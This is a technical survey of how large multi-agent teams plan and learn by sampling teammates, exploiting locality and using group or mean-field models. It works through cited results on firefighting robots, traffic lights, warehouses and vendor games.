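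Eck and colleagues compared I-POMCPO with two simpler agents over 100 runs. One, NestedMDP, planned as if it could see the whole state and as if everyone else acted at random. The other went to a random fire within reach. I-POMCPO earned significantly more than both in every version except the fourth, where it only matched NestedMDP, whose agents all concentrated on a single shared fire. In the fifth version, which had the most shared fires, NestedMDP never put out a fire, because the fires looked equally good to its agents and they chose among them at random.

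Surprisingly, in every version except the simplest, agents earned more when they modelled fewer neighbours, and they put out more fires with less suppressant. Each decision had a fixed time limit, so a planner with fewer models to run could simulate more futures. In the 5-second example with 99 teammates, modelling only 20 raises the number of simulated futures from about 505 to 2,500, which reduces the standard error of a comparison between two options from 3.8 points to 1.7. In the simplest version, which had one shared fire and one type of agent, the planner could simulate enough futures even when it modelled everyone, so modelling fewer neighbours only made its predictions worse.

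The result in the fifth version has a second explanation. Modelling only some neighbours made agents lean towards one shared fire, which broke the tie that had made NestedMDP fail. The tests do not separate the effect of this lucky bias from that of the extra simulations. The other three versions are better evidence for the trade-off between modelling and simulating. The advantage of sampling would shrink on a faster processor, because a planner that models everyone would simulate enough futures in more tasks.

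### Sampling in mean-field learning

Mean-field methods give each agent the average behaviour of the others, which keeps the input to its policy small. But computing this average requires information about every neighbour at every step. Several recent methods estimate the average from a sample of neighbours.

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) considers a global agent that learns from k sampled local agents. With enough training data, the error in its value estimates is at most about 2/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many sampled agents. The method can store its training data by listing the state of each sampled agent or by counting how many are in each state, and the analysis uses whichever is smaller. With 20 sampled agents and three possible states each, the corresponding factor in the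 amount of training data is 72,000 for counts and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for lists. Even with counts, the total amount of data for three states grows roughly with k⁶, so sampling four times as many agents to halve the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

A uniform sample works poorly if some teammates matter much more than others. Suppose a warehouse robot only has to avoid the ten others in its own aisle. If it samples 20 of its 99 teammates at random, it will pick about two of those ten on average, and modelling the other 18 won't help it.

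*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two agents, for example according to their distance. An agent draws κ neighbours with probability proportional to this strength, then passes the fraction of them in each state to a policy that all agents share. In the warehouse example, every draw would come from the ten robots that matter. The agent takes a new sample at each step, so an unlucky draw does not last as it does in I-POMCPO.

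The agents learn this policy in a smaller simulated team of κ + 1 agents, so neither training nor acting takes more computation per agent as the real team grows. Learning still takes a lot of memory. If each robot has three possible states and four actions, 20 sampled robots can be spread over the 12 state-action combinations in about 85 million ways. That is far fewer than the 4 × 10¹⁴ ways for 99 robots, but still too many for a robot to encounter each one often, so larger problems need a neural network or another approximation.

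Anand and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks roughly as 1/√κ. They argue that a faster rate is unlikely, because mean-field learning with the whole population has a matching limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9, three states, four actions and κ = 20 sampled neighbours, their bound on the gap is about 224, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 10 in total. Bringing the bound below 10 would take a sample of about 16,000. In simulations of a robot warehouse, though, the return rose steadily with κ and approached that of a policy using the whole population.

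The proof also requires rewards and dynamics to change smoothly as agents change state. Under this assumption, moving one of 99 robots to a different fire can change a reward of at most 60 points by only about 1.2 points. The huge fire violates the assumption because the thirtieth robot there adds all 60 points, so the guarantee does not apply to the firefighting problem.

Larger samples always did better in Anand and colleagues' simulations, whereas smaller ones usually did better in the wildfire tests. The difference is probably due to the deadline in the wildfire tests. Anand and colleagues' agents do their heavy computation in training and then look up an action, so a larger sample does not leave them less time to choose one.

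### When distant teammates don't matter yet

To use a weighted sample, the agent must still decide how much each teammate matters. In many tasks with movement, it can decide this from distance alone. For example, a firefighting robot planning ten steps ahead can ignore any teammate that is more than ten steps from every fire the robot might visit.

*Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) formalises this observation as a locally interdependent multi-agent decision process. Each agent has a position and can move at most one unit per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only if they are within a distance R, for example because they might collide. Each agent can see and communicate with others within a larger distance V. Agents linked by a chain of such contacts form a group, and each group chooses its actions together using only the information its members have.

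Two agents just outside each other's view need roughly (V − R)/2 steps to come within R, because each can close the distance by one unit per step. Whatever happens between them lies at least that far in the future, and discounting makes it less important. DeWeese and Qu prove that the loss compared with a central controller that sees everything is at most

β γᶜ⁻¹ / (1 − γ), where c = (V − R)/2, rounded down

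and β is a constant for a given task and planning method. With a discount of 0.9 and R = 1, increasing the visibility from 3 to 21 reduces the bound by about 61 per cent. No policy limited to this visibility can do much better in the worst case, because an earlier lower bound has the same form.

Locality also reduces the number of situations a planner has to consider. On a square grid with M cells, n agents can be arranged in Mⁿ ways. Members of one group must be close together, so once one agent's position is fixed, the others lie within a square with sides of 2(n − 1)V + 1 cells. If this square contains m cells, the number of possible group states is at most n × M × (m + 1)ⁿ⁻¹. For five agents with a visibility V of 3 on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, this is about 8 × 10¹⁷ states instead of 10³⁰. The number of agents is still in the exponent, so this reduction helps only if groups stay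 small, and a group of 99 would still be unmanageable.

### A hundred agents in small groups

DeWeese and Qu tested this in a simulation of 100 agents moving between rooms. An agent earned 100 points for reaching its assigned exit and lost 500 if it came within one cell of another agent. Each agent could see three cells away. The planner computed good actions only for groups of up to three. Agents in larger groups followed a simple rule. They usually headed for their exits, sometimes moved at random, and drew a new move if the first would cause a collision.

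Over 1,000 steps, the agents were alone most of the time and reached 7,705 exits without a collision. Each agent reached between 67 and 86 exits, so none got stuck.

| Group size | Share of groups over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 4 or more | 0.9% |

The planner used no neural network, and its precomputed values covered more than 99 per cent of the groups' decisions. The environment made this easier, because agents waited outside a room until its entrance was clear and no room ever held more than 13 agents. The result also comes from one long run and was not compared with any other method. With a visibility of 3, the theoretical guarantee is at its weakest (c = 1), so it cannot explain the good performance, which is probably due more to the low density.

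Agents that ignore everyone out of sight can get stuck moving back and forth. In one test, an agent stands between a square worth 200 points, which another agent occupies, and a free square worth 50. It approaches the better square, sees that it is taken and turns back. After one step it can no longer see the other agent, so it forgets about it and turns round again. DeWeese and Qu call this "penalty jittering". To prevent it, they have each agent remember where it last saw others and predict where they have gone since. With enough memory, the agent in this example reaches the free square. It scored 2,328 points, against 2,000 for agents without memory and 2,405 for the best possible plan.

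Memory can also mislead an agent. In another test, two agents had to separate, choose the same setting out of sight of each other and then meet. One ran into a third agent that neither had known about and had to choose a different setting, while the other assumed that the original plan still held. They met with mismatched settings and scored 0. Agents without memory gave up on meeting and scored 2.7, and the best plan scored 95.7. The error arose because a relevant agent was out of sight, not because of how the first two predicted each other. No prediction based on what they had seen could include the third agent.

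### Simulating one region at a time

Locality can also make training faster. The usual approach simulates the entire team in one large environment, so adding agents makes every step slower. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each agent its own simulator, which covers only the agent's surroundings. A learned predictor supplies the outside influences on those surroundings.

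This works because the outside world often affects a region through only a few variables, which Suau and colleagues call influence sources. A traffic light controls one junction, and the rest of the city affects that junction only through the cars arriving on its four incoming lanes. Given which lanes have a car arriving, information about traffic elsewhere doesn't improve the simulator's prediction of the next step. Each agent therefore needs one predictor for four yes-or-no variables. A team of 100 needs 100 predictors, whereas it would need 9,900 models if each agent modelled every other traffic light separately.

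Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the method briefly runs the large simulator with the agents' current policies, records what enters each region, and trains each predictor on these records. In the second, all agents practise in parallel in their own small simulators. After training, each agent acts on its local observations and does not use the predictors.

Suau and colleagues tested this with 4, 25, 49 and 100 agents, on traffic lights and on warehouse robots that collect items from shelves shared with their neighbours. Training 100 traffic lights for 4 million steps took under six hours, compared with an estimated ten days or more in the large simulator, and the resulting policies were better. Agents that practised with untrained predictors did badly, so the predictions mattered. The large simulator still has to produce the records, which takes longer as the system grows,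 but the traffic task needs only 80,000 steps of them.

The predictors go out of date as the other agents learn. In the traffic task, it was important to retrain them at least once every million steps. In the warehouse, training them once at the start was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the policies worse. Suau and colleagues suggest that a fixed predictor gives each agent a steadier environment to learn in, even if its predictions are somewhat wrong. They also prove that an outdated predictor leads to the same best policy if the best action is better than the next best by a large enough margin. The prediction error this allows is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps remaining, so the guarantee is weaker for long tasks.

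The method needs a designer who knows which variables connect the regions, and regions that affect each other weakly and through few variables. Total memory use rises steeply with the number of simulators, although it can be split across several machines.

### Updating beliefs with the nearest neighbours

A third use of neighbourhoods is to limit whose beliefs an agent compares with its own. Kim's paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, presents Geometric Belief Spaces (GBS). Each agent has a belief over possible states of the world, such as the location of a hidden target, and GBS represents the whole team's beliefs as a point in a space with few dimensions. At each update, an agent moves its belief towards those of its nearest neighbours and towards its own observations, while a small extra term keeps the team's beliefs from becoming identical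 too early. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the team's size, so an agent in a team of 40 has about seven.

Kim timed one belief update with 5 to 40 agents and compared GBS with three alternatives. The recursive method nests beliefs two levels deep, so one agent models a second agent's beliefs about a third. The neural method uses a small trained network, and simple averaging moves every belief towards the team's average. The table shows how fast the update time grew with the number of agents n and the results of two tests with 15 agents.

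| Method | Growth in time | Success at finding hidden targets | Agents choosing correctly when 40% of observations mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | n^1.80 | 70% | not tested |
| Neural | n^0.49 | 60% | 73% |
| Simple averaging | n^0.38 | 80% | 76% |
| GBS | n^0.95 | 80% | 95% |

With 40 agents, GBS took 1.19 milliseconds per update and was 17 times faster than the recursive method, partly because it doesn't model beliefs about beliefs. The near-linear growth in update time may not last in larger teams. GBS still compares every pair of agents when it places their beliefs in the space, and Kim expects this quadratic part to dominate as teams grow.

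Restricting each agent to its nearest neighbours saved time with little apparent loss in success rate. In a separate test with 15 agents, comparing each agent with all the others took 1.42 milliseconds and succeeded in 75 per cent of searches, while comparing it with only the usual number of neighbours took 0.34 milliseconds and succeeded in 70 per cent. Each success rate comes from only ten searches, too few for a five-point difference to be meaningful. The same GBS settings succeeded in 80 per cent of searches in the main comparison and 70 per cent in this one.

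Simple averaging matched GBS at the search task and was faster. GBS did better when some observations were false, because it gives less weight to observations far from the team's average belief. When Kim removed this weighting, GBS fell to 76 per cent, the same as simple averaging. The speed therefore seems to come from the nearest-neighbour structure, and the resistance to false observations from the weighting. Simple averaging could probably use the same weighting. GBS also did better in a test without false observations, in which ten agents had to agree on one of five options and only some received information. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for simple averaging and 13 per cent for the neural method. All these methods require agents to share their beliefs, which the firefighting robots cannot do without a radio.

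### Rare robots, crowds and shared resources

Sampling assumes that the teammates a robot leaves out resemble those it models. A random sample of 20 includes the only robot with foam for fuel fires about one time in five. If the sample misses that robot, the planner predicts that no foam is coming, even when it is. If the sample includes it and it heads for the fuel fire, the planner scales one robot in 20 up to the whole team and predicts about five robots with foam. A larger sample reduces this overestimate but can still miss the foam robot. Treating the foam robot as its own type avoids both errors because the planner then always models it, but this requires knowing in advance that foam matters.

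Sampling also fails to capture when teammates act together. If 20 robots from one fire service all go to the same fire or all stay away, a sample will contain about four of them. Their shared decision changes the estimated share of robots going to that fire by about 0.2, but the multinomial draw then treats each robot's choice as independent.

Modelling only nearby agents fails in crowds, where robots most need to coordinate. The navigation test worked because groups averaged 1.15 agents. A huge fire needs 30 robots close together, and contacts between neighbours would link them all into one group. DeWeese and Qu's planner would then fall back on its simple rule for groups of four or more. Anand and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that consider only each agent's immediate neighbours, since in a dense network those can include almost everyone. Sampling within a large neighbourhood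 reduces the work, provided the robots in it are alike.

Effects can also travel further than agents. Burning embers may start a fire several kilometres away, and one blocked junction can hold up traffic across a city. In such cases, a safe neighbourhood has to cover everything the effect can reach within the planning period, which may be the whole system.

A shared resource can make distance irrelevant. If the robots refill at one depot with ten places, a robot on the far side of the forest can take the last place as easily as a nearby one. The buildings that shared a limit on electricity use had the same problem, and a price coordinated them. A local simulator can use the length of the depot's queue in a similar way, treating it as an influence source and predicting that one number without modelling the robots in the queue. This works as long as each robot has little effect on the queue.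 If 30 robots leave the huge fire to refill together, their own decisions create the queue, and a predictor trained on quieter days will wrongly predict that there is room for each of them.

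## Replacing individual models with group models

A robot that samples 20 of its 99 teammates has no model of the other 79, which may include the only one with foam. It could instead cover every teammate with group models, each representing several agents. In the simplest arrangement, a robot models the members of its own group individually and treats every other group as a single unit.

### The cost of two levels

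Suppose n robots form groups of g. Each robot has g − 1 others in its own group, and there are n/g − 1 other groups, so the number of models it keeps is

(g − 1) + (n/g − 1) = g + n/g − 2

Suppose n agents are split into groups of g, and each agent models the other members of its own group individually and every other group as a single unit. Each agent then needs (g − 1) + (n/g − 1) models. Small groups leave many groups to model, and large groups leave many members. The derivative, 1 − n/g², is zero at g = √n, which gives the minimum of 2√n − 2 models. For 100 robots in groups of ten, each robot needs 9 + 9 = 18 models instead of 99. The minimum is quite flat, since groups of 5 and groups of 20 both need 23.

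Groups can form larger groups. If 1,000 robots form ten brigades, each with ten crews of ten, a robot models the 9 others in its crew, the 9 other crews in its brigade and the 9 other brigades, or 27 in all. With n agents and L levels, the minimum number of models per agent is L(n^(1/L) − 1).

| Robots | Every teammate separately | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 18 | 11 |
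| 1,000 | 999 | 61 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 198 | 62 |

A robot planning under a deadline can use the time saved to run more simulations. If drawing an action takes 10 microseconds for either a group or a single teammate, a robot with 18 models can simulate about 2,800 ten-step futures in 5 seconds, compared with 505 when it models all 99 teammates individually.

These figures assume groups of equal size. With five fire services of 20 robots each, every robot would need 23 models, but if one service had 60 robots and the others ten each, a robot in the large one would need 63. *HYDRAVIPER*, a method from *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), has the same problem when it divides agents into teams to avoid listing every joint action. One very large team would remove most of the benefit, so the method looks for teams of roughly equal size that interact with each other as little as possible.

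Physicists use a similar hierarchy to calculate gravity among many particles. *Fast approximate Bayesian multidimensional scaling with consistency guarantees* (2026) describes the best-known version, the Barnes–Hut algorithm. The algorithm divides space into four squares, then keeps dividing each square until none holds more than one particle. Each larger square stores a summary of its contents. To calculate the force on a particle, the algorithm treats a square as one particle if the ratio of its size to its distance is below a threshold, and otherwise uses the smaller squares inside it. Relaxing this threshold makes the calculation faster but less accurate. A firefighting robot could use the same rule, with separate models of the robots at its own fire and one model for all those on the far side of the forest.

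A single hierarchy for the whole team can put two neighbouring agents in different branches if a boundary falls between them. *Controlling Smart Matter* avoids this by centring a separate hierarchy on each agent, which receives averages over larger groups of agents at greater distances.

### What a group model can contain

An average action, like the one in mean-field methods, is the smallest group model, but it cannot represent a joint decision.

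A distribution over counts can represent a fire service whose 20 robots either all go to the huge fire or all stay away. It takes 21 numbers for one fire, or 1,771 for all the ways the robots can divide themselves among four actions. This gives the planner the model of the whole service that the counting procedure needs.

A third option is to model a group by its shared goal. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes work that treats a cooperative team as one collective agent and infers the team's goal from its actions and instructions. An observer that knows the goal can predict the team's behaviour in situations the observer has not yet seen. For example, a fire service protecting a town will probably move to whichever fire threatens the town next.

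The model can also describe one representative member and assume that the rest behave the same way. This suits groups whose members follow the same policy independently.

Group models can also learn faster. In the earlier example with two types of robot, two sightings of the same robot at fire C raised the belief in "largest first" to 0.98. If all 20 robots in a service are known to share a type, two sightings of different members give the same 0.98 for the whole service. With separate models, those sightings would give the observing robot no information about the other 18. But if one of the two robots it saw was of a different type from the rest, the observing robot is wrong about 20 teammates instead of one.

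### Two players for each cluster

Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2012), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, used group models to work out how a large number of self-interested agents should act. Their main example has vendors who each choose one of a few places to sell from. Vendor x earns

πₓ = bₓ + Σ A(x, y), summed over every other vendor y in the same place

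where bₓ is a baseline and A(x, y) is the effect of y on x. A sandwich stall might help a drinks stall, while two drinks stalls take customers from each other. The effects differ between individual vendors, so the game has no exact symmetry to exploit. With 100 vendors and two places, a full table of payoffs would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰.

The method replaces this table in three steps. It starts with a record of everyone's choices and earnings over a few rounds. It represents each vendor as a point whose coordinates are the vendor's average earnings in each place. It then groups vendors with similar averages using k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points. K-means can give different results on different runs, so the method runs it several times and keeps the clustering that predicts earnings best.

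The second step fits an equation for each cluster and place. With clusters A and B and places L and R, the predicted earnings of a member of A at L are

β₀ + β₁ P(L|A) P(L|B) + β₂ P(L|A) P(R|B) + β₃ P(R|A) P(L|B) + β₄ P(R|A) P(R|B)

where P(L|A) is the fraction of cluster A at L, and linear regression supplies the β values. The equations assume that members of a cluster earn similar amounts from the same choice, that they affect others in similar ways, and that their choices combine linearly.

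The last step is to solve a smaller game between the clusters. Treating each cluster as a single player in this game gives poor recommendations, because it ignores what one agent could gain by acting alone. Suppose 50 drinks vendors and 50 sandwich vendors are all at L. Each vendor loses 2 points for every competitor of the same kind there and gains 1 for every vendor of the other kind, so everyone earns −98 + 50 = −48. If all the drinks vendors moved to R together, they would still compete with one another but lose the benefit of the sandwich vendors, and each would earn −98. A cluster acting as a single player therefore stays at L. But a drinks vendor who moved alone would earn 0, so each one has a reason to ignore the plan.

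Ficici and colleagues fix this by giving each cluster two players, called twins. When the method calculates one twin's payoff, that twin stands for a single member and the other twin stands for the rest of the cluster. To other clusters, each twin represents half of the members. The method then looks for an equilibrium in which both twins use the same strategy, and one always exists. In such an equilibrium, a member does best under the fitted payoffs by following the cluster's strategy when the others do.

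In a test with 100 vendors, two product types and 15 recorded rounds, average regret (how much more an agent could have earned with a better fixed choice) was 3.06 with twins and 17.56 with one player per cluster. Vendors who repeated whatever had earned them most in the recorded rounds had a regret of 64.44. The twins made less difference when there was more data. With 200 vendors, they reduced regret from 33.56 to 5.48 after three rounds, but only from 2.06 to 0.94 after 15.

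The team also tried a game that breaks the linearity assumption. Ten agents each decide whether to visit a bar, earning 4 points if there is room, −6 if it is full and 0 for staying at home. The payoff for going depends only on whether total attendance passes a threshold, as with the huge fire. The twins method still kept average regret between 0.48 and 0.84 for three sizes of bar. An existing method did clearly worse for two of the sizes when it split the agents into two equal groups, but with five groups it did significantly better than the twins method for one size. All ten agents had the same preferences, so this game tests the effect of the threshold but not the clustering.

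Grouping helps only if the number of clusters stays small, because the size of the model grows exponentially with the number of clusters instead of the number of agents. Each payoff equation has one term for every combination of cluster choices, plus a constant, so ten clusters with four actions each would need about a million terms per equation. The twins game would then have 20 players and about 10¹² combinations. The method also runs offline, for an analyst who has data on every agent, whereas a firefighting robot would have to build its groups while it worked.

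### Grouping the agents that send requests

Creech, Criado Pacheco and Miles (2021), in *Resource allocation in dynamic multiagent systems*, studied an agent that learns during the task and has little memory for learning. Their example is a car that answers requests from other vehicles for its position, its speed or news of congestion. The car must decide in advance how to divide its resources among these kinds of request. Nearby vehicles care most about position and distant ones about congestion, so the car needs to learn what its requesters value. A separate model for each vehicle could take too much memory or computation. If the car uses a single model for all of them, the many requests from other vehicles overwrite what it learned about one vehicle before that vehicle asks again.

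Their algorithm, MG-RAO, divides the requesters into groups and treats each group as one requester. The resources that the agent sets aside for learning determine the number of groups. The agent keeps a table W with a row for each group and a column for each kind of task, where each row is the best split of resources for that group. After a requester has used a result, it reports how valuable the result was, v, and the agent updates its table:

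W ← W + α v E, then rescale each row to sum to one

where α is the learning rate. E is a second table of the same shape that records how recently each group asked for each kind of task. The latest entry is 1, and the others shrink by a fixed factor after every update. Earlier allocations can therefore receive part of the credit for the result.

The car can apply only one split at a time, so it blends the rows. It gives more weight to groups that send many requests and to groups whose rows are far from an even split. An uneven row suggests that the allocation matters to that group.

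In the largest simulation, Creech and colleagues varied the number of groups and measured the gain over an agent that always splits its resources evenly.

| Groups | Gain over an even split | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 96.6% |
| 25 | 19.5% | 99.4% |
| One per requester | 19.6% | 100% |

Five groups gave most of the benefit. This is a fairly easy test of grouping, because the agent blends its models into a single decision, so mistakes about individual requesters can partly cancel. Separate models helped much more when requesters kept leaving and returning. In that simulation, one model for everyone gained 3.3 per cent over an even split, while a model per requester gained 7.1 per cent because the agent still had its old model when a requester came back.

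The groups were fixed, and the algorithm did not choose them by similarity, so a faulty requester with erratic demands could be in any group and spoil the model for its other members. Creech and colleagues suggest regrouping requesters by how predictable they are, but did not test this.

### Bi-level Mean Field

Mean-field Q-learning, described in the section on counting, gives each agent the average action of all its neighbours, even when those neighbours are very different from each other. *Bi-level Mean Field* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups agents during training and gives each agent two averages, one for its own group and one for the rest.

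The method first describes each agent with a short vector. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses the agent's state, observation and action into a probability distribution over such vectors. It is trained to produce vectors that contain enough information to reconstruct the state and action and to help predict the value of the agent's next state. Agents whose behaviour has similar consequences therefore get similar vectors. Using a distribution instead of a single vector helps filter out random variation. At regular intervals, k-means sorts the vectors into a fixed number of groups, so an agent can change group as its behaviour changes.

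Next, the method calculates the average action of each group. Agent j in group m receives the average for the neighbours in its own group, ãⱼ, and a weighted average for the other groups:

ãₘ = Σₙ wₘₙ ãₙ / Σₙ wₘₙ

where ãₙ is the average action of group n and wₘₙ is an attention weight for how much group n matters to group m. The agent then learns the value Q(s, aⱼ, ãⱼ, ãₘ) of its own action aⱼ given the two averages. With four actions, the averages add eight numbers to the network's input, however many agents or groups there are. This goes further than the two-level scheme above, because the agent has no separate models even of its own group.

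Attention between groups takes far less computation than attention between agents, because 100 agents form 9,900 ordered pairs while five groups form only 20. GAT-MF, an earlier method that weights each neighbour separately, has to process pairs of agents. In a task with 50 firefighters and 50 burning houses, Zheng and colleagues' method took 18,655 seconds, 31.3 per cent less than GAT-MF's 27,162, and used 15.9 per cent less memory. These figures do not measure how much time and memory grouping adds to plain mean-field learning, which needs neither an encoder nor clusters.

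The method slightly outperformed GAT-MF on the firefighting task and clearly outperformed plain mean-field learning. It also had the best final scores in a game where 25 agents chase 50 targets and in a battle between two teams of 64. Zheng and colleagues then increased the number of agents in the battle without further training.

| Agents in the battle | Best method without groups | Bi-level Mean Field |
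|---|---|---|
| 128 | 318 ± 29 | 397 ± 15 |
| 288 | 566 ± 182 | 613 ± 170 |
| 512 | 1,019 ± 145 | 1,189 ± 348 |

The advantage is clear at 128 agents, but with only three training runs per method, the results for larger battles vary too much to be conclusive. Either removing the learned grouping or replacing the variational autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder made training slower and the final score lower. Adding groups beyond a certain number made little difference.

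The theory supports grouping less strongly than the experiments do. Zheng and colleagues prove that the approximation error lies between −2K and 2K, where K limits how fast the slope of the value function can change. Yang and colleagues' bound for a single average has the same form, so the proof does not show that using groups reduces the error compared with a single average.

### What a group model gets wrong

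Suppose nine of the ten robots in a group always go to fire A and one never does. A group model that learns only the average gives each member a 90 per cent chance of going. It correctly predicts that nine robots will go on average, but it also gives a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, that all ten will go, when the true probability is 0.

If fire A is small, it needs ten robots, and going there is worth 20 points to an outside robot only if exactly nine others go. Exactly nine others are certain to go, so the trip is worth the full 20 points. Under the group model, the probability of this is 0.39, so the trip appears to be worth less than 8 points. The robot may therefore go elsewhere and leave the fire one robot short.

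The error comes from treating differences between members as randomness. If member i goes with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and the average is p̄, the variance of the number who go is

n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The group model keeps only the first term, which is 0.9 here. The second term is also 0.9, so the true variance is 0. A group model based on an average can therefore overestimate the variance of a mixed group. It can also underestimate the variance when agents plan jointly. For the 20 robots that all go or all stay away, treating the choices as independent gives a standard deviation of 2.2 robots, but the true figure is 10.

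Averaging what a group's members observe has a similar weakness. It cancels errors that differ between members, but *SIGMA* (2026), a method that groups agents and combines their information, points out that disturbances shared within a group can remain. If smoke hides a fire from all ten robots in a group, averaging their reports won't reveal it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO-LLM*, bound the error from using a single average of the neighbours' states. The difference that this makes to an agent's predicted return is at most

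(L / 2w) σ²

where σ² is the variance of the neighbours' states, w is the smallest weight on any neighbour and L measures how sharply the return can curve. If the agent keeps a separate average for each subgroup, the average variance within the subgroups replaces σ². This is never larger, and it is smaller whenever the subgroups have different averages. In a line of vehicles, for example, the cars ahead and the cars behind often move differently, so one average describes both badly. Coding "goes to A" as 1 and everything else as 0, the ten robots have a variance of 0.09. Separating the one that never goes reduces it to 0.

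The bound assumes that returns change smoothly, so it does not cover fires with thresholds. The variance can still be used as a warning, and Chen and colleagues have their agents choose more conservative actions when it is high.

### When grouping is safe

The same flawed model does almost no harm at the huge fire, which needs 30 robots. Suppose the group of ten behaves as before, with nine always going and one never going, and each of the other 89 robots goes with probability 0.2. An extra robot is decisive if exactly 29 others go, and the chance of this is between 8 and 9 per cent under both the true probabilities and the group model. The error about the ten has little effect because the number going from the other 89 varies much more. Grouping is therefore safest when the outcome depends on a total over many agents and each group contributes only a small part of the uncertainty.

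The other main requirement is that the members of a group are similar. Braun, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams*, study a cooperative team with a fixed number of clusters. Members of a cluster follow the same dynamics, with independent random disturbances, and affect other agents only through the distribution of states in their cluster. The paper proves that a central controller of a finite team can then plan optimally from these distributions, without knowing which member is in which state. As the population grows, the best plan no longer needs a central controller. Each agent can act on its own state and the cluster distributions, and all members of a cluster can share one policy. The planner can find this policy by solving a problem with one representative agent per cluster, and the result is nearly optimal for a large finite team.

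For five fire services with identical robots, this would mean five representatives. However, the conditions exclude two cases from earlier sections, because robots that follow a shared order do not have independent disturbances and a leader whom 20 others copy affects them as an individual. The theorem also assumes the clusters are already known. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on these methods, still lists populations with different kinds of agent as a direction for further research.

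### Splitting groups and tracking outliers

Agents in a group can change until they are too different to treat as one. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping*, Nooshi and He (2025) address this by splitting and merging groups during training. Their agents move shared bikes between districts of Manhattan, and each group shares a policy. A network turns each agent's recent states, actions and rewards into a vector, and the method measures how far members are from their group's average vector. If the average distance passes a threshold and the group is large enough, k-means splits it in two. Two groups merge if they are close enough. The method regroups more often when members are drifting apart.

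On data from 1.2 million bike trips, the full method met 77.2 per cent of requests, compared with 75.1 per cent without splitting and merging groups. A single policy for all agents met 43.8 per cent and separate policies met 51.2 per cent, so having groups mattered much more than adjusting them. The groups share policies rather than models of other agents, so the result is only indirect evidence for group models.

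A rule based on average distance can also miss a single outlier. In a group of ten, the robot that never goes to fire A has only a tenth of the weight in the average, and in a group of 100 it has only a hundredth. Lowering the threshold would catch it but also split groups whose members differ only by chance.

The alternative is to model the outlier separately from the group. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) tracks a few "major" agents individually and represents the many "minor" ones by a distribution. In one example, a truck is the major agent and the drones that bring packages to it are minor. The size of the planning problem does not depend on the number of drones. If rewards and dynamics change smoothly, the resulting policies approach the best possible ones as the number of minor agents grows.

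Cui and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms on five tasks with 20 minor agents. It did best on three, including the truck and drones, where it scored 1,479 and the better standard algorithm scored 804. The standard algorithms did better on the other two, keeping a formation around a moving leader and pushing a large object to a target. The method gives all minor agents in similar states the same action probabilities, which may be too coarse for tasks like these.

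In the firefighting example, the robot with foam would be a major agent. Each outlier adds at most one model, so a robot with 18 models and ten outliers would need at most 28. In exact counting, each outlier instead multiplies the number of configurations.

Cui and colleagues' method requires the designer to name the major agents in advance. A robot that only tracks groups could find outliers itself by counting, for each teammate, how often the group's prediction has recently failed. Three absences in a row would suggest an outlier, because a teammate that went to fire A 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step, would have only about a one in a thousand chance of being absent for three given steps. Ninety-nine such counters take almost no memory or computation, but the robot has to be able to recognise its teammates individually, which is hard in smoke.

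## How agents sort themselves into groups

To use a group model, a robot must know which teammates belong together. The clusters in the previous section came from a designer, from an analyst with records of every agent, or from a clustering step during training, as in Bi-level Mean Field. A firefighting robot that has just met 99 unfamiliar teammates may have none of these sources.

In distributed grouping, agents sort themselves into groups at run time without a central coordinator, each using only what it knows. The phrase describes a family of methods and does not seem to be the established name of any one of them. For example, *GTDE* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) calls its closely related technique "adaptive grouping".

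Few methods let agents sort themselves into groups. In most, a designer fixes the groups or a central learner finds them. Most methods also group something other than agent models, such as the value estimates that guide training or the messages that agents send, so their results are only indirect evidence for group models.

### Groups fixed by a network

Traffic lights and power generators don't move, so a designer can use a map to group them. *Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with f-MAT, a method for agents that exchange messages while they act. f-MAT adapts the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), in which agents choose their actions one after another and each attends to all the others.

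f-MAT adds a virtual node, called a factor, for each group. An agent can belong to several groups. In each layer of the network, every factor updates its vector by attending to the members of its group, and then every agent updates its own vector by attending to the factors of its groups. Two agents in the same group can therefore influence each other after one layer, and agents in overlapping groups after two. All the agents then choose their actions in parallel.

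Each layer of f-MAT makes on the order of m × S comparisons, where m is the number of groups and S is the size of the largest group, while full attention among n agents makes n². In one test, 144 agents each control a gate at one crossing of a 12 by 12 grid. A gate can face along its row or its column, and traffic moves through a line only if all 12 of its gates face along it. The rows and columns form 24 groups of 12 agents, which gives 24 × 12 = 288 memberships. Each layer uses every membership twice, once from agent to group and once from group to agent, so it makes 576 comparisons instead of 144² = 20,736.

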